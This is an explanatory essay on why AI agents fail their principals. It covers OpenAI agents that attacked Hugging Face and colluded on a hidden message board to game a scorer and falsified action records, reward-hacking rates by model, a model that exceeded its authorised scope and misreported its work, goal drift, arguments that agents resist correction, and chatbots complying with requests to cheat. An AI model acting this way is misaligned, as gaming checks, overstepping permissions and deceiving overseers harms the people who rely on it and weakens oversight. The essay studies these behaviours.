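In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

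Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they began to look for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. It was a serious breach, but it belongs in the category of pursuing the score because that was apparently the reason for it.

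It is also strong evidence that understanding what people want isn't enough to make an AI system do it. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the proof of success that the test required. They didn't just submit it, because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have cheated successfully without doing anything more. The agents knew what the testers wanted and put great effort into making it look as if they had done it. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified record of the agent's actions, all on a small scale.

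Pursuing a score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to provide information for the rest. The investigation covered only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't show how the others behaved. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

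### Newer comparisons between models

Since then, two groups have compared how often different companies' models cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created a test called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the test gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 comes next at 39%, followed by Gemini and DeepSeek at 75% and Grok at 78%.

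The most recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models for reward hacking, another name for pursuing a score instead of the task's real goal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
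| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The two tests give Claude Opus 5.5 different rates, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often it would cheat in a real bakery. All of the models can presumably understand a written task, but some cheat in more than half of the trials and others hardly ever do. This gap suggests that how companies train their models matters more than whether the models understand the instructions. It is also evidence against the view that every capable system must pursue a high score at the principal's expense.

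However, a model with a low rate may be hiding its cheating. METR said in June that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide what they do from monitors. We can't tell from the published rates whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less or is better at hiding it.

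### Exceeding the authorised scope

A system may pursue the right goal and still do something its principal never allowed, as the gym-booking assistant seems to have done when it cancelled a stranger's reservation.

OpenAI cited this kind of overreach as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back, and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". There is little public evidence. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*,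 but the original report didn't name them.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Someone who limits a household assistant to one shop faces the same tradeoff.

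A newer model can also be better at respecting limits. Earlier in September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both assessments come from the company that makes the models, but publishing the later, unfavourable one went against its interests.

### Agents that drift from their goal

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually move to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated stock market and four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each agent managed a fund with the stated goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not directly tell it to switch.

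The researchers measured the share of its available budget that each agent put into stocks that served its goal, and compared this with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters. Those told to minimise emissions had scores from 0.25 to 0.37. When the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal, drift fell significantly for every model.

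Some of the high scores under the simpler instructions may not be failures of obedience. A human manager who kept receiving complaints from investors might reasonably wonder whether the fund still wanted profit at any price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. They also responded more strongly to firmer instructions, relative to their starting scores. Perhaps models that are good at inferring unstated wishes also infer them from people who have no authority to change the goal. Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands for a change.

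In a harder version, the agents had to maximise profits for between 2 and 64 quarters as a step towards reducing emissions. They were then supposed to switch back and sell their high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. But in the most difficult setting, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking followed by pressure to continue, it had a drift score of 0.72 for failing to sell what it already held.

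Claude 3.5 Sonnet also never stated the wrong goal when the researchers asked at the end of a run. So it could describe its assignment correctly while leaving an important part undone, a small, controlled example of the gap between understanding and action. The drift is probably best classified as exceeding the authorised scope, because agents that drifted kept serving a goal they did not have, or no longer had, permission to pursue.

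Further experiments suggested that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Filling the history with meaningless text of the same length caused much less drift than the original profit-seeking phase. Repeated examples of the agent giving nonsense answers caused more drift as they accumulated. However, most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and all four models are now two years old.

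### Whether strong optimisation must go wrong

Maier and colleagues argue that such failures are more than separate mistakes that developers can fix one by one. Their argument is about how developers select a model through training, while the bakery's agent selects actions after training.

It begins with what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

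shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Training stops before it finds the best available model, it uses limited data, and no model of finite size can represent every possible solution. Each of these limitations causes an error that can't be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, which never happens in practice. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants.

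This part of the argument is convincing but doesn't establish much danger. An image classifier that makes one mistake in a million also fails to meet its objective perfectly. The danger depends on what happens to the gap when developers push the score as high as they can.

Maier and colleagues draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. Let *M* be a model's score and *G* its real value to the developer. The gap between them is

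ξ = M − G

If extreme values of *G* are more common than extreme gaps, a very high score usually indicates a very good model, and optimisation remains useful. If extreme gaps are more common, the highest-scoring models are mostly those with the largest gaps. The score may then become useless, or further optimisation may make the real outcome worse. Maier and colleagues call this last case *strong Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law about measures that become targets.

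Suppose the real quality of candidate models ranges from 0 to 100, and one candidate in a thousand exploits a loophole that adds between 500 and 5,000 points to its score. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates has about a 1% chance of choosing one that exploits the loophole. With ten thousand candidates, the developer is almost certain to choose one. That choice is little better than a random one if the loophole is unrelated to quality, and worse than random if exploiting it makes a model perform worse at its real task.

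The argument is weaker when Maier and colleagues apply it to general-purpose AI. They acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of probability distributions, and that nobody can tell in advance which case applies. They still call strong Goodhart a "plausible default", because the gap can grow along the many dimensions that the objective leaves out. But not knowing what happens at the extremes doesn't make the worst case likely. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, these results also describe unlimited optimisation, while developers stop training and penalise models for straying too far from an earlier version.

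GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of reward hacking also suggests that AI systems can improve without cheating more, if the test is sound. The test may not be sound, because the cheating rate is itself a score that developers may optimise.

In the final step of their argument, Maier and colleagues claim that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves, gather resources and resist correction because these help with almost any goal. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute how inevitable this is. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. Their argument gives good reason to leave a safety margin, but it can't determine how large the margin should be or show that current systems have already passed the danger point.

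### What remains of the objection

The objection is mostly right that current AI systems don't misread instructions. None of the major cases from 2026 depends on a model misunderstanding an ordinary request. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their solutions, which they would have had no reason to do if they hadn't known what the testers intended.

Developers are still working on how AI systems interpret instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the document. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that, under the revised spec, models should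 follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and check when a person might not endorse their own request on reflection. That would help the bakery's owner, who may not have thought about what happens beyond 100 deliveries.

Clearer instructions are worth giving even to a model that already understands what the principal wants. Mazeika said that a plain rule such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, and firmer wording reduced drift in the simulated fund. Such rules probably work more by giving the principal's wishes extra weight against other influences on the model than by explaining those wishes. They don't work reliably enough to replace other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring alongside efforts to improve the models.

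So the bakery's agent would probably know that the owner didn't want to lose £1,500 a day. It might still deliver 300 cakes because its training had rewarded high numbers, or because it kept going when it should have asked. Its understanding of the owner could make the problem harder to notice, since it could also tell what kind of report would reassure them.

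## How setting a goal lets people avoid knowing what they asked for

An owner may also be happy to be reassured. Someone who would never tell an employee to sign customers up for a weekly cake without asking them can tell an agent to maximise deliveries, then not look into where the extra orders came from. This owner loses sight of the means when giving the instruction, without anyone hiding anything and before long use could dull their attention. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about research on this behaviour, the psychologist Zoe Rahwan contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

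*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people instruct others when lying pays. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (Disabled World, 2025), a repost of the institute's announcement. About 5,100 of them took part in the main studies, and the rest presumably in supplementary experiments.

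### The die-roll experiments

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one US cent for every point reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same ten numbers, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program to report for them, using one of three methods:

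- **Rules.** For each face of the die, participants chose the number the program should report. To cheat, they had to enter, for example, that a 1 should become a 6.
- **Training data.** Participants chose one of three sets of examples for the program to imitate. The reports matched the rolls in one set, were sometimes too high in another, and were all sixes in the third. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, which left some doubt about what the program would do.
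- **A goal.** Participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Each position had a target total, which participants didn't see, and the program altered rolls at random until it reached the target.

In the first study, the researchers assigned each of 597 people to a method. In the second, which had 801 participants, people offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half did, and the second study's percentages exclude them.

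| Method | Fully honest (study 1, study 2) | Full cheating (study 1, study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | 95%, 95% | 5% or less in both |
| Rules | 75%, 77% | 14%, 12% |
| Training data | 51%, 47% | 40%, 39% |
| Goal dial | 12%, 16% | 29%, 43% |

These are shares of people, not of die rolls. Full cheating means asking for a six every time, and the remaining participants asked for something in between.

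Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they set the dial to "maximize accuracy", so all six other positions counted as cheating, including one that added only about four cents. If everyone had set the dial at random, 14% would have counted as honest, which is close to the actual share. But random choices would also have put only 14% at "maximize profit", and two to three times as many people chose it, so many participants clearly wanted the money.

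Most of the difference between the dial and the training data was in partial cheating, which rose from around 10% of people with the training data to 59% with the dial in the first study and 40% in the second. This may be partly because the dial had five intermediate positions and the training data offered only one intermediate choice. Full cheating wasn't consistently more common with the dial. The main findings held when the researchers compared total points reported, which doesn't depend on where they drew the line between honesty and cheating.

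### Why a vague goal might make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues argue that people turn down some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. People who write rules for a machine have to spell out the lie, but setting a goal lets them ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine, which gives them what the researchers call plausible deniability. People were less honest when they chose training data than when they wrote rules, and least honest when they set a goal with a dial, which fits this explanation.

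Other results fit this explanation less well. Rules leave nothing vague, yet people who wrote them were about 20 percentage points less likely to be honest than people who reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this. One possible reason is that a person writing rules decides to lie only once, while a person reporting ten rolls has to decide each time. The experiments can't separate this from the effect of handing the job to a machine.

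The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when they could use training data or a dial, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. If people were looking for an excuse, more of them should have delegated when the method gave them a better one, although they may not have known in advance how comfortable they would feel using the dial.

*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation more directly. In the experiment, 788 people used the same kind of dial, and some also saw a table of what the program would report at each position. If people cheated because they could avoid knowing what the machine would do, the table should have made them more honest. But the average position, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, which was not a statistically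 significant difference. Participants with the table tried more positions before choosing and better predicted what the program would report, so they hadn't ignored it.

When Engelmann and colleagues changed the dial's labels from "accuracy" and "profit" to "honesty" and "cheating", participants chose more honest settings. The average position fell from 4.80 to 3.56, and the share choosing the most honest position rose from 11% to 30%. Under the original labels, participants considered high settings more permissible and felt they had been more honest.

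People seem able to know exactly what a machine will do for them without admitting to themselves that it is cheating. This loss of awareness differs from the one Köbis and colleagues emphasise, and giving people more information about the machine won't necessarily fix it.

### Other explanations

The wording of the dial may explain much of the result. Participants could reasonably wonder whether experimenters who offered a setting called "maximize profit" were giving them permission to use it. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but these labels don't refer to dishonesty either. Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because even with "honesty" and "cheating" on the dial, far fewer people were fully honest than when they wrote rules. That comparison is rough, since it is between two studies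 with different participants.

The stakes were also tiny, since a participant could earn at most 25 cents by lying and only the researchers lost anything. The stakes were the same for every method, so they can't explain the differences between methods, but the rates might change if there were more money or an obvious victim. Behaviour in the die-roll game does predict fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, but the studies that showed this tested people who reported their own rolls.

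Another possible explanation is a weaker feeling of responsibility. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern. In the study by Engelmann and colleagues, guilt was low in every group, and neither the table nor the labels changed it. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because people with a good excuse may feel little guilt.

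The effect seems to occur with human agents too. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing the agents' past reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. By choosing one, they could get cheating done without ordering it. They were more willing to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a game where group members must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose agents who would give the least to others, and donations fell.

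Ambiguity may matter more than whether a person or a machine is involved. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes a die-roll experiment in which either a human or a machine checked people's reports. People cheated to a similar extent in both cases unless the rules for checking were ambiguous.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Most people who use AI agents write to them instead of turning a dial. Köbis and colleagues therefore asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The writers said that 25% of their instructions asked for cheating. This is about the same as with rules, and far below the 84% to 88% who cheated with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

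Ordinary language makes it easy to set a vague goal, but most of the writers didn't use that vagueness to cheat, which seriously limits the main finding. The task may have encouraged them to be explicit, because they had just watched videos of honest and dishonest instructions being carried out. Some instructions were still open to interpretation, since independent human readers thought 40% of them asked for at least some cheating.

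The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machsine agents to declare 82.9%. The gap was statistically significant but small, and independent readers saw no difference between the two sets of instructions. None of these participants used a dial, so we don't know whether people using one would cheat as readily if a charity lost money.

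The evidence is therefore strongest for software that offers ready-made goals, such as a pricing tool with a "maximise revenue" setting, and weaker for agents that take typed requests from their owners.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to language models and to new groups of people, who earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted. When the principal wanted full cheating, the agents complied at these rates:

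| Agent | Die-roll game | Tax game |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 42% | 26% |
| Language models | 93% | 61% |

In the die-roll game, human agents responded to these requests with complete honesty half the time, even though honesty cost them money. In the tax game, according to Köbis and colleagues, humans and machines were equally likely to declare the full income, at 35%. Another 39% of the human responses declared part of it, which machines rarely did. The overall difference between humans and machines remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions meant for humans and vice versa, so it didn't depend on principals addressing the two differently.

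In a separate test of four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. All four complied less often in the tax game, but still more than 58% of the time. The researchers suggest this may be because models associate tax with familiar ethical rules.

They then tried three warnings. One said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, and another said that misreporting this particular result was dishonest. The third told the model, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's message.

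In the die-roll game, GPT-4 usually did not comply under any of the six combinations. The other models still usually complied unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Across the four models, a prohibition placed there reduced the odds of compliance by more than 99% in the die-roll game and by 94% in the tax game. Even after the die-roll reduction, a model that had complied 98% of the time would still comply about 28% of the time. In the tax game, warnings in the user's message mostly worked well, except with Llama, but a specific reminder in the system prompt made no significant difference.

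A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add an instruction forbidding it. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating, much as the bakery's owner would have to foresee each way of inflating deliveries. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

The difference between human and machine agents also affects what people know about the requests they make. An employee who refuses to falsify a tax return makes the employer hear what the request amounted to, whereas an employer whose machine agent complies can still claim not to have known.

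### Principals who mean no harm

Everyone in the die-roll game could see the true rolls and knew that higher reports paid more. The experiments therefore don't show how often well-meaning people overlook harm, as when an owner asks for more deliveries without thinking about the staff's lunch break. Some people in the tax game were honestly confused, but the researchers excluded 257 of 993 recruits for giving instructions that made no sense, mostly because these recruits had misunderstood how the tax worked.

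When a principal wanted honest die-roll reports, human and machine agents almost always provided them. This is only partly reassuring, because an honest report of a die roll is easy to define, whereas an agent told to "run my bakery honestly" has far more to work out.

The findings apply best to people who have some reason to suspect a problem and some reason not to ask. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of an Airbnb host who would never meet the neighbours to fix prices, but might use a pricing algorithm that has the same effect, even after reading about the risk. A similar case is an owner who suspects that many of the 300 daily orders are unwanted subscriptions but enjoys the record figures.

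There is some evidence that such people also misjudge what they stand to gain. Participants who chose higher settings on the dial tended to underestimate what the program would earn them, even though the most accurate predictions earned a bonus. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that this may have been self-justification. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because at the highest setting the program reported the maximum possible total, so any mistaken prediction had to be too low.

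These two kinds of owner need different help. A display of staff hours would help an owner who had forgotten about them. An owner who would rather not think about unwanted subscriptions might look at a complete list of them and still count them as growth.

### Who is responsible for the result

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Nils Köbis divides responsibility among users who encourage unethical behaviour, even subtly, developers who leave out basic safeguards, and interface design, which can make vague requests easy. He proposes recording what people delegate, setting stronger ethical defaults, and limiting instructions that state only a goal in areas such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement.

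Rahwan points out that records can't settle what a user intended. A log may contain the instruction "maximize my profit" without showing whether it was innocent or a hint to cheat. It would make more sense to ask what the user could reasonably have found out, and whether they kept the money. By that standard, the bakery's owner is responsible for the unwanted subscriptions, because the owner could have read the order book and the money went into the bakery's account.

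The same standard can put more responsibility on the developer when only the developer knows how a tool works. Köbis and colleagues cite two American cases from 2024, both against companies selling the tools. The Justice Department sued RealPage over software that recommended rents, which the company had marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The Federal Trade Commission approved an order against Rytr, whose software could turn vague guidance into detailed false reviews. Market pressure may not make developers more careful because, as Köbis notes, customers may prefer a system that helps them cheat without feeling bad about it.

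People often delegate a goal when they can't list the steps, so limiting goal-only instructions would make it harder for them to delegate. Interface designers could instead describe the likely result in plain words and let people keep doing the task themselves. After trying both, 74% of participants in the written-instruction studies said they would rather do similar tasks themselves than delegate them. In the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, 20% of the people whose dial was labeled "maximize cheating" still turned it all the way up, so plain words won't stop everyone, but these people could hardly claim to have misunderstood the setting.

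## How people lose track of delegated work and the skill to judge it

A bakery owner who wants to know what the agent is doing can still lose track of it. Suppose the owner reads every order in the first month and finds very few mistakes. Reading them all starts to feel like a waste of time, so the owner reads fewer. The owner then finds fewer mistakes, which makes the agent seem more reliable. After a year without checking orders, the owner might read a bad one and not recognise the problem.

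Each step makes the next more likely, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. None of the main studies follows the same people through the whole sequence.

| Step | In the bakery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system is usually right, so people check less | The owner reads a quarter of the orders | Experiments on attention, and a survey |
| People who check less see fewer errors | Most bad orders go out unseen | Simple arithmetic, though how people react is conjecture |
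| Skill fades or never develops | The owner forgets what a normal order looks like | A randomised trial on learning, and weaker evidence on losing a skill |
| Later checks catch less | A bad order looks fine | Mostly conjecture |

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers faced this problem in factories and aircraft long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, and both jobs become harder as the machine improves.

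Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to Mackworth's in 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge added that operators won't monitor a machine effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time, a problem researchers now call *automation complacency*. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

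Taking over from automation is difficult because operators who only watch get out of practice. A practised operator can move a chemical process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one sends it swinging above and below the target. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the next generation of operators would never have run plants by hand, as the first people to supervise automated plants had.

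If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell which of those decisions to accept. Bainbridge considered judging them an impossible task. That seems too strong for the bakery, where an owner who can't plan a rota as well as the agent can still notice that a baker has worked twelve days in a row.

### Why people check less

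Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies of dials and control panels, but some newer experiments involve AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which doctors reading mammograms became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from software. In another, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was pointing out growths.

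In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for office work at least once a week. The participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that AI could do each task. The odds of reporting any critical thinking fell by roughly half with each additional point (a regression coefficient of −0.69), but rose by about 30% with each additional point of confidence in their own ability.

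This could be complacency, but it could also be good sense, since a person who asks ChatGPT to tidy the tone of an email doesn't need to check the result as closely as a contract. People's confidence about the particular task predicted whether they thought critically, but their general trust in AI didn't, which suggests that many were judging where a check was worthwhile. Lee and colleagues didn't inspect the work, so they couldn't tell whether those judgments were correct. All of the answers were self-reported, and people may not remember the times they didn't think critically.

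Some participants did not check for reasons unrelated to the system's track record. Forty-four said they lacked time, including a salesperson who could lose the job for missing a daily quota. Another 58 described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. An owner in either position would check little even if the agent made mistakes every day.

### When output grows faster than review

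The clearest case of too little time for checking comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the changes join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

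The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month (2.09 times as many), and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Because the number of active developers also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

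| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed at all rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

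He and colleagues found little sign that this decline came from reviewers approving AI-written code carelessly. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, attracted about 9% more comments after the target was announced, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The comparison is limited because the company decided which changes to label, and by the end few lacked the label. Still, overload explains these figures better than misplaced trust does. Company policy also caused part of the decline, because managers began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

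*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI projects at 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a small number of very prolific people may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. Their work was already reviewed less often in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, when the rate was about 50%.

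*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. These findings can both be true if people leave more AI-written changes unreviewed but examine the ones they do review more closely.

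### Why the failure rates stayed flat

At the company that He and colleagues studied, code didn't fail more often later, as one would expect if less review had let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed fell slightly. After an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers call the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the shared code, "essentially flat", though it was 91% before and 85% after, according to a footnote.

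These results are evidence against the simplest pessimistic view, that quality falls when people review less. Much of the earlier human review may have been a formality, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. In either case, the company would have given up some human attention without losing much quality, at least during the study.

The merge rate can't show whether quality fell, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. Reversals are more informative, but someone has to notice a fault before the change can be reversed. Customers will notice if a page stops loading, but working code that no employee understands may cause no trouble until somebody has to change it. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

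Weaker checks can lower the recorded failure rate even when the agent's performance stays the same. Suppose the bakery's agent handles 1,000 orders a week and always gets 40 of them wrong.

| The owner | Orders checked | Mistakes spotted | Mistakes spotted per 100 checked | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and recognises 90% of mistakes | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Checks a quarter and recognises 90% | 250 | 9 | 3.6 | 31 |
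| Checks a quarter and recognises 60% | 250 | 6 | 2.4 | 34 |

An owner who cuts back to checking a quarter of the orders finds 9 mistakes instead of 36. A careful owner will allow for the smaller number of checks and correctly conclude that the error rate hasn't changed. But this correction stops working once the owner gets worse at spotting mistakes. If they miss a third of the mistakes they would once have caught, the error rate appears to fall by a third, which seems to justify checking even less.

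The arithmetic is certain, but none of these studies tested whether people respond by checking even less. Some workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues came close to describing this when they said they relied on AI for simple tasks because it had usually done well before. They could have known how well it had done only from the errors they had caught.

### Losing a skill

Budzyń and colleagues ran the best-known study of experienced people who seem to get worse after using AI. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how the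 doctors did without it.

In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Skill loss is only one possible explanation for the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could mean that those clinics' autumn rates were unusually high by chance.

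Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use the software, which is also lower than before the clinics had any AI, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising because such software raised detection by about 8 points on average across 20 randomised trials. Either the software barely made up for the skill the doctors had lost, or something else lowered every rate that winter. The data fit both explanations, but Budzyń and colleagues favour the first and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse.

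Even if AI was the cause, these doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. A lapse of attention might be quicker to reverse than a forgotten skill, but it would do patients the same harm in the meantime.

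### Never learning it

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a set of tools for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

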